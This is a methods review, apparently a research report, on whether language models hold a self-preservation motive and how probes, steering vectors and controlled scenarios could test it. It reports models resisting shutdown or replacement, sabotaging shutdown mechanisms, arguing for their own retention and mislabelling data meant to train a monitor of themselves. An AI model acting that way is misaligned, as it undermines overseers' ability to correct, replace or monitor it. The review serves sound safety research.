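If f is 0.5 in risky answers and 0.1 in safe ones, their projections differ by 0.4 × (p₁ − p₀). This holds whether the model made its choice because it wanted to survive, because it was playing a character, or at random and then justified it. New scenarios would give the same result because the risky answers would contain the same kind of explanation.

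Safe answers often mention shutdown too, for instance to accept it, so the vector probably tracks more than the topic, such as the attitude a text expresses. But the attitude in a text doesn't necessarily explain a choice. Sun and Zhang built a vector for forgiveness and used it to steer a model in a game with a partner who had betrayed it. As the steering grew stronger, the judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving. The model wrote about rebuilding confidence carefully and sent less money.

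Directions like this can also appear in a model that only reads the text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had the finished version of Gemma 2 27B answer questions in the role of many different characters, then fed the answers to the base version. The main axes of variation between characters were nearly identical in the two versions. The SurvivalBench answers would allow a similar check. If a different model reads Llama's answers and its own self-preservation vector separates risky answers from safe ones as well as Llama's does, the separation doesn't depend on Llama's reasons for choosing.

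The circularity affects the average projections in both formats. It also affects the comparison of layers, which uses the same projections, and the classifiers to the extent that they rely on the projections.

Another experiment has a similar problem. The researchers added one of three passages to the prompts. The first stressed that a model that is shut down can no longer complete its mission, the second stressed the benefits the model brings to society, and the third told the model to put long-term value first, even at a cost to someone's interests. All three raised the rate of risky choices in all three models. For Qwen3-8B, the first passage raised it from 8.2% to 46.4%. The third, which doesn't mention survival and comes close to recommending the risky choice, raised it to 17.5%.

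The researchers compared projections before and after adding the passages to show that the passages had strengthened the self-preservation characteristic, but they included only cases where the model had switched from a safe choice to a risky one. Because they selected cases by the change in the answer, a higher projection could reflect only the new answer's text. Cases where the model kept its safe choice would be more informative. If the projection rose there too, the passage would have changed something besides the choice and its justification, though that might only be how much the answer discussed survival.

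### Measurements before the answer

The projection at the last prompt token avoids the problem because the model hasn't written anything yet. If this projection predicted the choice, it would be much better evidence that something in the model's state comes before the decision. But the researchers report an increase only for the answers and give no separate score for the last prompt token.

Even a good score there would need a further control. Since a prompt's activations barely change between runs, this measurement can explain only why some scenarios lead to risky choices more often than others. For example, models took more risks in stories about military defence than in stories about psychological counselling. A projection could predict choices just because it differs between domains, so a researcher should compare it with a prediction based on the domain, role and crisis alone.

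*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) took its measurements somewhat later, using probes on the early part of a model's reasoning to predict whether its final answer would be safe. Measuring at that point would only partly help SurvivalBench, because the early reasoning may already argue for a choice.

Another option is to ask the model for only the number of its choice. This leaves no explanation to measure, but the activations can still carry content that the output lacks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models told to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence represented that word more strongly than usual.

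### What steering adds

Steering also avoids the circularity, because the outcome is the choice itself and not a projection of the text. The researchers added the vector at each step of the answer, multiplied by a coefficient, and counted risky choices:

| Model | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% | 3.1% | 8.8% | 29.2% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 7.1% |
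| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.2% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 9.0% |

The effect on Qwen3-8B is large. Its rate is lower at a coefficient of 4 than at 2, probably because more than 60% of its outputs at 4 repeated themselves endlessly. The effects on the other two models are small. At coefficients of −2 and 2, the DeepSeek model's rate moved by less than a percentage point from 7.5%. The paper's two unsteered rates for that model, 6.3% and 7.5%, differ by more than that. The changes between −4 and 4 are too large to be chance if each rate comes from 1,000 cases.

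The paper does not report any steering with random directions, which can have sizeable effects of their own. In an experiment on narratives, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. An effect of that size would not account for Qwen3-8B's 20-point rise, but it is larger than any effect in the other two models.

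Random directions are also too weak a comparison. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They worked at layer 20 in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Prompting for one theory made answers use that theory more and the other less. The two vectors, however, changed the use of both theories in the same way, and many pairs of steered answers were identical word for word. Most of each vector amounted to a general request to apply some ethical theory. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had different effects, so the test can detect differences between vectors when they are large enough.

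A self-preservation vector could likewise share a component with other trait vectors. Lu and colleagues found that the main difference among 240 trait vectors ran from traits typical of an AI assistant, such as calmness and conscientiousness, to traits such as flippancy and bitterness. Adding a self-preservation vector may therefore partly just move a model away from how it usually behaves, and vectors for ruthlessness or dishonesty might raise the rate of risky choices just as much. Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of 19 general traits were easy to amplify in Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest effect here.

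A reduction in bad behaviour doesn't identify its cause either. *Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* steered Gemma-3-27B-it with a vector derived from responses to Zen koans, and blackmail in a shutdown scenario fell by 46 percentage points. The paper found that this vector was separate from the model's representation of self-preservation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many vectors can have nearly the same effect on a model's output, so a vector that changes behaviour may not be the one the model itself uses.

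### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

At least three explanations fit the higher projections of risky answers. The vector may track text that expresses self-preservation, wrongdoing in general, or a motive of the model's own. They predict different results in the following comparisons:

| Comparison | Text about self-preservation | Wrongdoing in general | The model's own motive |
|---|---|---|---|
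| The model writes the thoughts of a human clerk who falsifies a report to keep his job | High projection | High | Low |
| The model makes a harmful choice that doesn't affect its survival | Low | High | Low |
| The researcher tells the model which choice to defend, and it defends the risky one | High | High | Low |
| A vector for another trait, such as ruthlessness, replaces the self-preservation vector | Separates the answers less well | Separates them about as well | Separates them less well |

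The paper includes none of these tests. The first needs the most care because a clerk and an AI system differ in more than whose survival is at stake. The second would also fix the benchmark's main weakness by separating survival from wrongdoing. Researchers could rewrite the existing stories so that the system keeps running whichever option it picks.

### The case for the researchers' reading

The researchers can point out that they built the vector from general questions and it still separated SurvivalBench answers in three models and at five neighbouring layers. A meaningless direction would be unlikely to do that. Prompts that stressed the value of staying in operation raised the rate of risky choices. Adding the vector also raised that rate, and subtracting the vector lowered it. These results fit well with a general tendency towards self-preservation that shows up in both the models'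 words and their choices.

Their claim is also more modest than the word "inherent" suggests, since they write that they do not intend to show that models truly have a personality. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly describes persona vectors in general as a summary of a representation, not a complete account of the mechanism. If a "self-preservation characteristic" means only a tendency to speak and choose in self-preserving ways, then the text of the answers is part of the characteristic, not a confound.

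On this reading, the correlation is a fair description of how the models behave, but it can't also explain why. Steering Qwen3-8B gives better evidence for an explanation. Subtracting the vector at a coefficient of 2 reduced the model's risky choices from 8.8% to 3.1%, which suggests that its ordinary choices depend on something the vector changes. Steering the same model with vectors for dishonesty and ruthlessness would show whether that something is related to survival.

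## Telling a model's own shutdown from shutdown in general

Every SurvivalBench story threatens the system the model plays, so the benchmark can't show whether a model treats its own shutdown differently from any other. Two studies from 2026 make this kind of comparison. Davaripour contrasted a model's own shutdown with that of another process, and Migliarini and colleagues put the same decision to a model from both sides.

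### Four kinds of scenario

Davaripour used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model. In each hypothetical shutdown scenario, the model chose between STOP, which accepts the shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. The study labeled the two options A and B and measured which letter had the higher probability as the model's next token.

The scenarios came in equal numbers from four conditions: the model's own shutdown, another process's shutdown, cases without termination, and ordinary tasks. There were 240 scenarios for training, 80 for validation and 192 held out, and each set had its own scenario families. Training covered themes such as power isolation and erasure, while the other two sets included handovers and questions of authority. Each scenario appeared twice, with the letters of the options swapped.

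A classifier first predicted whether a prompt was about shutdown. It used activations from three layers and scores for how strongly the model was inclined towards six concepts, including "survival", "termination" and "stop". It flagged 72 of the 96 held-out scenarios about shutdown (75% recall) and 8 of the 96 others, so 90% of the scenarios it flagged were about shutdown (its precision).

These figures measure how well the detector recognizes shutdown in general, because both kinds of shutdown counted as correct. It caught 34 of the 48 scenarios about the model's own shutdown and 38 of the 48 about another process. If someone used it to detect threats to the model itself, only 34 of its 80 alarms would be correct, or 43%.

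### Four changed answers

When the detector raised an alarm and the model preferred KEEP, the procedure tried to steer it to STOP. It tested up to five steering strengths, weakest first, and accepted the first that changed the answer without moving much probability away from the letters A and B. Davaripour had chosen this rule from the 160 candidates using only the training scenarios, so that search can't have inflated the later results.

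| Whose shutdown | KEEP answers eligible for steering (validation) | Changed to STOP | KEEP answers eligible for steering (held out) | Changed to STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 20 | 2 | 33 | 2 |
| Another process's | 19 | 0 | 51 | 0 |

All four changes involved the model's own shutdown, which might suggest that the direction acts on something specific to the self. But if two changes fell at random among the 84 eligible held-out answers, both would concern the model's own shutdown with a probability of

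(33/84) × (32/83) ≈ 0.15

Including the validation answers lowers this probability to about 0.03, but only if the four changes are independent. The held-out changes came from scenarios labelled H02_S05 and H02_S11, and the validation changes from V02_S05 and XV02_S05. The labels suggest that the scenarios in each pair belong to the same family. If only two of the changes are independent, the probability is about 0.19.

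The count also ignores how close each answer was to changing. Suppose the model preferred KEEP only slightly in some scenarios about its own shutdown, but more firmly in those about other processes. The same push would then change only answers about its own shutdown, even if it shifted the preference equally in both kinds of scenario. A better comparison would apply the push at one fixed strength in every scenario and measure how far the preference for KEEP moved, which would use all the data instead of only the few answers that changed.

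Another problem is that the procedure gets five attempts, which gives it more chances to succeed by luck. If a random direction had an independent 0.5% chance of changing KEEP to STOP at each strength, five attempts would succeed in about 2.5% of cases. The procedure's success rate on held-out answers was 2.4%. Davaripour acknowledges this problem and calls for a comparison that gets equally many tries, to separate the effect of searching from the effect of the direction. Testing random directions at the same five strengths, under the same acceptance rule, would provide that comparison.

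In each of these four scenarios, the model chose the same letter in both orders, so it preferred KEEP in one and STOP in the other. Its "shutdown avoidance" may have been a preference for a letter. The procedure steered only the version where the model answered KEEP, so a push towards the other letter would have looked the same as a push towards accepting shutdown. Applying the same push to the version where it answered STOP would distinguish the two, since a push towards the other letter would change that answer to KEEP.

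### A direction built from the score it moves

Most directions described so far come from differences between activations. Davaripour instead calculated which small change to the activations would most increase the model's preference for KEEP. If z is the score that the model gives to an answer before converting scores into probabilities, the preference is

s(h) = z(KEEP) − z(STOP)

Its gradient g lists how quickly s rises as each number in the activation h increases. Davaripour averaged the gradients over 24 training scenarios, half about the model's own shutdown and half about another process, and scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction v. Steering subtracts a multiple of v, and for a small step of size c,

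s(h − cv) ≈ s(h) − c × (g · v)

The preference for KEEP falls whenever g · v is positive, meaning the gradient on the new prompt points roughly the same way as the average gradient in training. The same method would yield a direction that moves a model from "tea" to "coffee". Because the method is designed to lower the KEEP score, a lower score isn't evidence that the model has a representation of survival. The direction still worked on new scenario families, which is informative but shows only that their gradients resembled those from training.

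New data can't remove this circularity, because the direction is defined using the outcome. A difference-of-means direction between shutdown and printer prompts doesn't have this problem, because it is computed without the answer scores.

Such gradients can also pick up the letters used to label answers. Gao, Peng and colleagues (*What Does Activation Steering Control?*, 2026) built steering directions from questions about whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, with each answer tied to a letter. They then reassigned the letters on test questions and left the directions unchanged. Averaged over four models, the steering followed the old letters more than the intended meaning under all five new assignments. A direction built from averaged gradients moved the scores of the old letters about twice as much as an ordinary contrastive direction of the same length (0.417 against 0.215).

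On a different set of moral judgements, however, the contrastive directions mostly followed the meaning. Davaripour also averaged the gradients over both letter orders, which should cancel much of any fixed preference for one letter. But a remaining letter effect could still have produced the four changed answers.

Gao and colleagues also found that a published direction for refusal strongly raised the score of the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but didn't increase refusals in free text. A shutdown study that measures only the answer letter could be misleading in the same way.

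Davaripour does not claim that the model has a motive, and suggests as a next step learning separate directions for the two kinds of shutdown. That would test more directly for an effect specific to the model's own shutdown, especially if each direction were tried on both kinds of scenario.

### One decision from two sides

Migliarini and colleagues based their role-reversal test on 1,000 comparisons between an installed system and a candidate that scored better on average, by 0 to 5 percentage points. Their self-preservation rate is the share of comparisons in which a model would keep the installed system when cast as that system but replace it when cast as the candidate.

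The rate exceeded 40% in 13 of the 23 models. The full set of outcomes is more informative than the rate alone. For four of the models, it was as follows (a few values differ slightly from the main results):

| Model | Keep in both roles | Replace in both roles | Favours its own side in both | Opposes its own side in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.2% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
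| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2.5% | 63.3% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |

A model that flipped a coin would have a self-preservation rate of 25%, so a rate of 28% could come from noise or from a real bias. Subtracting the last column from the one before it corrects for this, because coin flips would give equal rates in both. The difference is how much more often the model keeps the installed system when the model itself is installed than when it is the candidate. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking this is 32 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is −20, so its low self-preservation rate reflects some deference as well as consistency. In a later test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with lower scores.

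Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral role, in which the model judged two systems as an outsider. The model's decisions as the candidate mostly agreed with its neutral ones, but its decisions as the installed system often didn't. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency comes mainly from the model resisting replacement when it plays the installed system. But the candidate always had the better average, so replacing the installed system was usually the sensible choice. A model that simply argued for whichever side it was given would therefore show the same pattern of agreement.

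Some of the reasoning does look like advocacy. One model noted that the new system was better on all four measures, then wrote, "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention." The prompt had mentioned none of those factors. But when prompts explicitly warned that the losing system would be shut down, the rate changed little for the instruct version of Qwen3-30B and fell for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20b. A strong aversion to shutdown should have raised the rates, although many of the original prompts already mentioned shutdown.

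Other changes in wording mattered more. Describing the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the old model lowered the rate from 76.6% to 67.9% for the instruct version and from 54.8% to 36.5% for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers think this is because models resist a break in identity. The new description could also have made the upgrade sound less risky, which would make any adviser more willing to recommend it.

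A low rate can also mean a model didn't understand its role. Some small models interpreted "your model" as a third party, and the researchers left those models out of the main results. The researchers say the rate measures choices under constraint, not the motives behind them.

### Labels that words can't predict

The role reversal could be more useful for studying activations than for measuring behaviour. A probe that only distinguished the installed system from the candidate could easily be detecting wording rather than role, because the prompts call the installed system "established" or "legacy" and the candidate "new" or a "challenger".

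A better label combines the role with the outcome. Suppose two systems are running and a company will keep only one. The prompt tells the model which system it is, then announces the decision:

| The model is | The company keeps | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| System A | System A | Continues |
| System A | System B | Ends |
| System B | System B | Continues |
| System B | System A | Ends |

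Neither the role nor the decision predicts the last column. Write each as +1 for system A and −1 for system B. The model continues when their product is +1. A word-counting classifier can only add up evidence, giving a score of

a × role + b × decision

The two cases in which the model continues score a + b and −(a + b), and the two in which it ends score a − b and −(a − b). Each pair is symmetric around zero, so the classifier's AUC is 0.5 for any a and b. A threshold can still happen to classify three of the four cases correctly, so researchers should report the AUC instead of the accuracy.

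A linear probe that scored above 0.5 on new scenario families would show that the network had combined the two facts before the probe read them. This would be evidence that the network represents what happens to the system it has been told it is. A further set of prompts should use "you represent system A" instead of "you are system A". If the probe works equally well on those prompts, it detects whether the model's side won.

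A stricter test is to steer the model with the same direction when it is in the role of system A and when it is in the role of system B. If the direction favours the model's own continuation, it should push the model towards keeping whichever system it is. A direction that favours keeping A will have the same effect in both roles. A letter preference, a general preference for the status quo or a gradient of the "keep A" score would fail this test, though a direction for advocacy could pass it. Neither Davaripour nor Migliarini and colleagues ran such a test.

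### The same text from two speakers

Another way to isolate the self is to keep the text identical and change only its source. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) presented the same neutral text as the model's own message, a user's message or a system message. They fitted directions on 75 texts and tested them on 75 others with different wording.

In 13 of 25 openly available models, the activations distinguished the model's own message from the other two. Seven of these 13 models could also identify their own message, and none of the other 12 could. The researchers then edited eight directions per layer, giving the model's own message the values it would have had as a user's message. In all seven tests, which covered six models, the model stopped identifying the message as its own. It could still report the last number in the message, so the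 edit hadn't destroyed its ability to read the text. Editing eight random directions had a much smaller effect in most tests.

Formatting can be a confound even when the text is identical. In Qwen3.8-27B, the standard conversation format adds an empty reasoning block to the model's own messages. When Li and colleagues removed this block and the model answered without reasoning, the probability that it recognised a message as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

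A model that doesn't distinguish itself from others would be a poor place to look for a self-preservation motive, though recognising a message as one's own is different from caring about one's own shutdown. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger relative of the 0.8B model that Davaripour studied, didn't mark its own messages as its own. Nobody has reported the same test on the 0.8B model.

### Unfinished work and suspicious requests

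A model may resist shutdown for reasons that have little to do with itself. In experiments by Schlatter and others, some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Critics replied that the models had received conflicting instructions, to complete the task and to allow the shutdown. Zhang and colleagues note that stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced the sabotage in most models but didn't eliminate it. This fits the critics' explanation fairly well, although a model with a weak preference for staying on could also obey a clear order to allow shutdown.

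In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of ordinary programming work and gave seven models a way to check whether a request came from the authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the dataset. In an earlier version without the check, the rate was usually much higher. On one set of tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 47.5% of cases without the check and 11.7% with it, while Claude Fable 5 failed to comply in 23.0% without it and none with it.

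It is often reasonable to be suspicious of an unverified request. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none. A test that counts every refusal as self-preservation would give Gemini the better score, even though it was more easily fooled.

The reasons models gave also point to the task as the source of non-compliance. On the programming tasks where non-compliance was most common, 39% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious and 22% put the task first. One model treated a token-budget warning that told it to stop at once as a reason to hurry. In all three datasets, non-compliance was lowest when the message said that the task had been cancelled, as one would expect if models were mostly trying to finish their work. However, many responses gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the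 real one. Biyani and colleagues also caution that they tested only goals supplied in the prompt, so a model could still have other goals from its training.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence for both kinds of explanation by changing who or what would bear the cost of a decision:

| Decision | Rate when the agent itself bears the cost | Rate in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling deceptive transcripts used to train a monitor | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor a peer agent or a human employee |
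| Resisting a cost cut | 51% if the agent will go | 64% if an ordinary tool will go |
| Resisting an order to uninstall itself | 10% | 54% if this also destroys a clinic's only copy of its notes |

The first comparison is good evidence that consequences for the agent can matter, because only the target of the monitoring changed. The second, however, is evidence against attributing all resistance to self-preservation. An experimenter who had tested only the agent's removal might have done so after seeing resistance in half the episodes.

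Different changes also affected how often agents cited each reason. When the threat was restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while cases citing the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases citing the task but didn't change the share in which agents cited their own fate.

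Resisting shutdown to finish a task can be just as dangerous. Zhang and colleagues also count it as self-preservation, citing theoretical work showing that almost any goal can give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. But the difference matters for claims about a model's internals, because a direction that represents unfinished work would predict resistance in many experiments without representing the model's own continuation.

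Davaripour's four conditions could distinguish self-protection from a response to unfinished work if the experiment also varied whether the shutdown interrupts the task. If unfinished work causes the response, the response should appear whenever a shutdown interrupts the task, even when the shutdown stops only a separate program that the model depends on. If the model is protecting itself, the response should still appear when the task is complete and only the model's own process will stop. The shutdown request should carry a verified signature in every condition, so that doubts about its authenticity can't explain the difference.

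## Control conditions and held-out splits for a claim of self-preservation

If a model resists shutdown even when its task is complete and only its own process will stop, unfinished work can't be the reason. Other explanations remain, such as a preference for one answer letter, a habit of continuing dramatic plots, or a steering direction that damages the model, and each needs its own comparison. A researcher can leave out most of these comparisons if she claims only that the model represents shutdown, but she needs nearly all of them to claim that a wish to survive drives its behaviour.

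### Controls for the four claims

A control condition differs from the test condition in only one way. For a probe, the control is another set of prompts, and for steering it is usually another direction.

Published studies offer several useful controls. Davaripour compared the model's own shutdown with another process's and reversed the answer order, and Zhang and colleagues varied who or what stood to lose from a decision. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested steering on seven behaviours, including survival instinct, in four models. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) audited a vector meant to stop a model from telling users what they want to hear. Xu and Sun used the vector for a competing trait as a control. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes how role-play complicates the search for deception, which suggests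 controlling for role-play in shutdown tests too.

In the table, "synthesis" marks a control inferred from the errors in the brain-imaging and AI cases rather than taken from a study that used it this way.

| Claim | Control | Explanation it tests | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents shutdown | Harmless notices with matched wording, length and tone | Vocabulary or urgency | Synthesis |
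| It distinguishes its own shutdown | Another system's shutdown | The topic of shutdown | Davaripour |
| It distinguishes its own shutdown | Role and decision crossed, so that neither alone predicts the model's fate | Words such as "you" or "legacy" | Synthesis |
| It distinguishes its own shutdown | Shutdown notices in fiction or quotation | Any "you" in the text | Synthesis, from a problem described by Smith and colleagues |
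| It represents its own shutdown as something to avoid | Harmless changes to the model, such as a new name | Any news about the model | Synthesis |
| It represents its own shutdown as something to avoid | An equal threat to the task but none to the model | Unfinished work | Zhang and colleagues, for behaviour only |
| It represents its own shutdown as something to avoid | Unrelated outcomes that the model reliably chooses or refuses | A response to shutdown without any aversion | Synthesis |
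| That representation drives behaviour | Answer options in reverse order | A preference for a letter | Davaripour |
| That representation drives behaviour | Random directions of matched strength | Any disturbance | Raj; Luo and colleagues |
| That representation drives behaviour | Vectors for other traits | A general change of character | Xu and Sun |
| That representation drives behaviour | Tests of general ability | Damage to the model | Raj |
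| That representation drives behaviour | The same direction with the model in opposite roles | A preference for the installed system | Synthesis |

The claims build on one another, so anyone who makes the last one needs every row.

The prompt controls work best as matched sets. In this invented example, the office assistant has already finished and saved its report, and the notices differ by as little as possible. The other columns give the scores to expect from four probes, each of which detects a different thing:

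| Notice | Deletion of anything | News about the model | Setback to its work | The model's own end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operators will delete this assistant tonight. | High | High | Low | High |
| The operators will delete this scheduler tonight. | High | Low | Low | Low |
| The operators will rename this assistant tonight. | Low | High | Low | Low |
| The operators will delete this report tonight. | High | Low | High | Low |
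| Translate into French: "The operators will delete this assistant tonight." | High | Low | Low | Low |

No two columns are the same, so the researcher can tell from the pattern of scores what a probe detects. With only the first two notices, she could not distinguish a probe for news about the model from a probe for the model's own end. She needs many sets with different storylines, because with only one set a probe could be responding to the word "scheduler" itself. She should also read the activations at the same point in each prompt.

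### Whether the model takes the role as its own

Anyone who writes "its own shutdown" assumes that the model identifies with the system in the prompt. Smith and colleagues show why this assumption needs checking. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false reassurance, but it also narrated the agent's posture and racing adrenaline, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked it what job whoever wrote such prompts most likely had, it often guessed AI safety researcher, a guess it rarely made for real users' prompts.

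Other prompts seem to change what a model believes about itself. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. After the MASK prompts, a single request to stop role-playing almost always restored Gemini's usual identity.

A prompt that tells a model it is an email system called Alex may lead the model to treat Alex as itself or only to write Alex's part. If it is only writing Alex's part, a probe that detects Alex's impending end has found something about a character. A shutdown study could therefore compare three versions of each scenario: one about the model under its real name, one about a character it plays, and one about a character in a story it reads. The researcher could also ask the model to stop role-playing and say who it is, but only after saving the activations, since the question may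 change how the model treats the scenario.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish reflexes, such as an opossum playing dead, from strategies, such as a poker player bluffing because of what the other player will think. A model could have learned a reflex of objecting whenever a prompt mentions shutdown, whatever the consequences. The researcher can test this by keeping the shutdown notice and changing what follows from it, for instance by adding that the system will restart a minute later with its memory intact. A response that protects the model's continuation should then weaken, while a reflex should stay about the same. The test is imperfect because nobody knows whether a model would count the restarted system as itself.

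### Controls for steering

A good probe can't replace a steering experiment. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, across 50 behaviours, the distance between positive and negative examples explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering success. So the third claim in the table could be well supported while the fourth remained untested.

The usual control for steering is a random direction of the same length. Such a direction is nearly orthogonal to the vector under test. In Qwen3-14B, which Luo and colleagues studied, the cosine similarities between the two had a standard deviation of only 0.014. Random directions may also have little effect on the model's behavior, which would make them easy to outperform.

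Luo and colleagues therefore matched directions by their effect on unrelated text. They measured this with the KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering:

KL = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

Here p is the probability without steering and q the probability with it. They adjusted the strength of every direction until its average divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11, and only then compared the effects on behaviour. The real vector moved the behaviour score by 4.23. They compared this with 320 directions of each of three kinds:

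| Control directions | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Directions that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation in the activations | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Built from the real pairs of examples, with the two labels swapped at random in each pair | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The real vector stands out much less against directions built from the model's own activations. With the swapped labels, its p-value was 0.016, which missed the threshold of less than 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance. But this comparison is probably too strict, because the swapped-label directions probably contained much of the trait they were supposed to lack. A quarter of them had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat it had similarities of 0.80 to 0.93. Researchers should report all three comparisons,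 along with how closely the control directions resemble the real one.

Raj used similar controls, including random directions, shuffled labels and matched KL divergence. The real directions changed behaviour substantially more than any of these three controls. Random directions can push behaviour either way, so their average effect may be small even if some have large effects. A fair comparison therefore has to set the real directions against the full spread of control effects.

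Vectors for other traits test whether the effect has anything to do with survival. A study could use some closely related traits, such as ruthlessness and dishonesty, and some distant ones, such as formality. The test that Xu and Sun propose asks whether each vector raises its own trait's score more than the competing vector does. They also show when this test can't succeed. For small changes, two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c can differ in their effects by at most a fraction

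√(2 × (1 − c))

of the largest effect that any direction of that length could have. If the self-preservation and ruthlessness vectors have a similarity of 0.99, this is 0.14. Their effects will then be almost the same whatever the vectors represent, and the researcher has to build better-separated vectors before she can conclude anything about survival.

Steering can also change answers by making the model less capable, so Raj set limits on this loss in advance. The 953 questions about survival instinct fell into three groups: 572 for building the direction, 191 for choosing the layer and measuring the effect of each strength, and 190 for the final test. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer by its effect on behaviour, then the most effective strength that kept the estimated loss on three ability benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, allowing for uncertainty. Raj could not change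 these choices afterwards, even if the final test failed.

The effects on behaviour were strongly correlated between the validation and test results (rank correlation 0.945), but the settings stayed within the ability limits less reliably. Of the settings chosen under the 1-point limit, only 37.5% both changed behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point limit. This is probably selection bias again, since a setting can pass a strict limit by chance on the questions used to choose it. Some settings that passed also damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks.

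For shutdown scenarios, I would also ask the steered model who is going to be shut down, when, and what it could do about it. None of these studies used this simpler check. A model that answers incorrectly may accept shutdown only because it no longer understands the situation.

### What a negative result means

If a probe fails all of its tests, the model may have no self-preservation motive, or the method may be unable to detect one. Running the method on a positive control, a model known to have the motive, helps to distinguish these two explanations.

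The difference can be large. Suppose that 10% of models have the motive and that the method raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. If the method finds nothing, the probability that the model has the motive anyway is

0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9 × 0.95]

where d is the method's detection rate. With a detection rate of 95%, the probability falls from 10% to 0.6%. With a rate of 50% it falls to 5.5%, and with a rate of 5% it stays at 10%, so the negative result is worthless. Without a positive control, nobody knows which of these cases applies.

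Luo and colleagues used 100 control directions of each kind in their first screen. After correction for three comparisons, the smallest p-value it could have produced was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have met their threshold of 0.01. They increased the number of control directions to 320. They also tested a vector with an obvious effect, which is to make a model continue English text in French. It passed every part of the test in two models, which showed that passing was possible.

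For self-preservation, the models trained by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, are a good starting point. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to treat its continued operation as worth protecting. GPT-4.1 wrote three answers to each of 454 questions about topics such as AI budgets, retirement policies and fictional shutdowns, which gave 1,362 training examples. The researchers made three versions:

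- **One-shot:** GPT-4.1's first answers, written from instructions that made continued operation a central value.
- **Rewrite:** the same answers with more explicit reasons for continuing, such as the loss of accumulated context.
- **Stripped:** the rewritten answers without the first-person stake, but with the same practical recommendations.

They then tested the models in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, each with up to eight turns of conversation. A judge scored the conversations from 1 to 10 for self-preservation, and the rewrite version scored highest. In one scenario, a user of a university help desk repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The model recommended keeping itself available during the migration to a new system, and the judge gave the conversation an 8.

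The stripped version is a poor negative control, though it looks like a natural one. When the model is asked whether it wants to keep answering questions, the rewrite model's training answer begins "Yes, I do want to", while the stripped answer describes maintaining the ability to answer questions as "useful". Both answers then argue for continuation. A probe that gives both models a high score may therefore be working correctly, while one that separates them may be detecting first-person wording rather than self-preservation.

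A better negative control would be a model trained on answers that accept shutdown, with the same questions, answer length and writer. The writer matters because training Qwen3.5-4B on GPT-4.1's rewrites lowered its score on difficult science questions more than training it on its own rewrites did. A probe that compared the model trained on GPT-4.1's rewrites only with the original could be detecting lost ability or GPT-4.1's style.

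The researcher could then run her whole method on both models, without knowing which is which, to see whether it identifies the one with the trait. She should measure activations on identical prompts before the models answer, because otherwise the activations would only reflect the arguments the models were trained to write. This use of the models is this report's own suggestion, since de la Fuente and Conmy tested behaviour but did not test probes.

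The number of models limits what such a test can establish. The study trained each version with three random seeds. If a method found the trait in all three, we could say with 95% confidence only that its true detection rate is above about 37%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Twenty successes out of twenty would raise that bound to about 86%.

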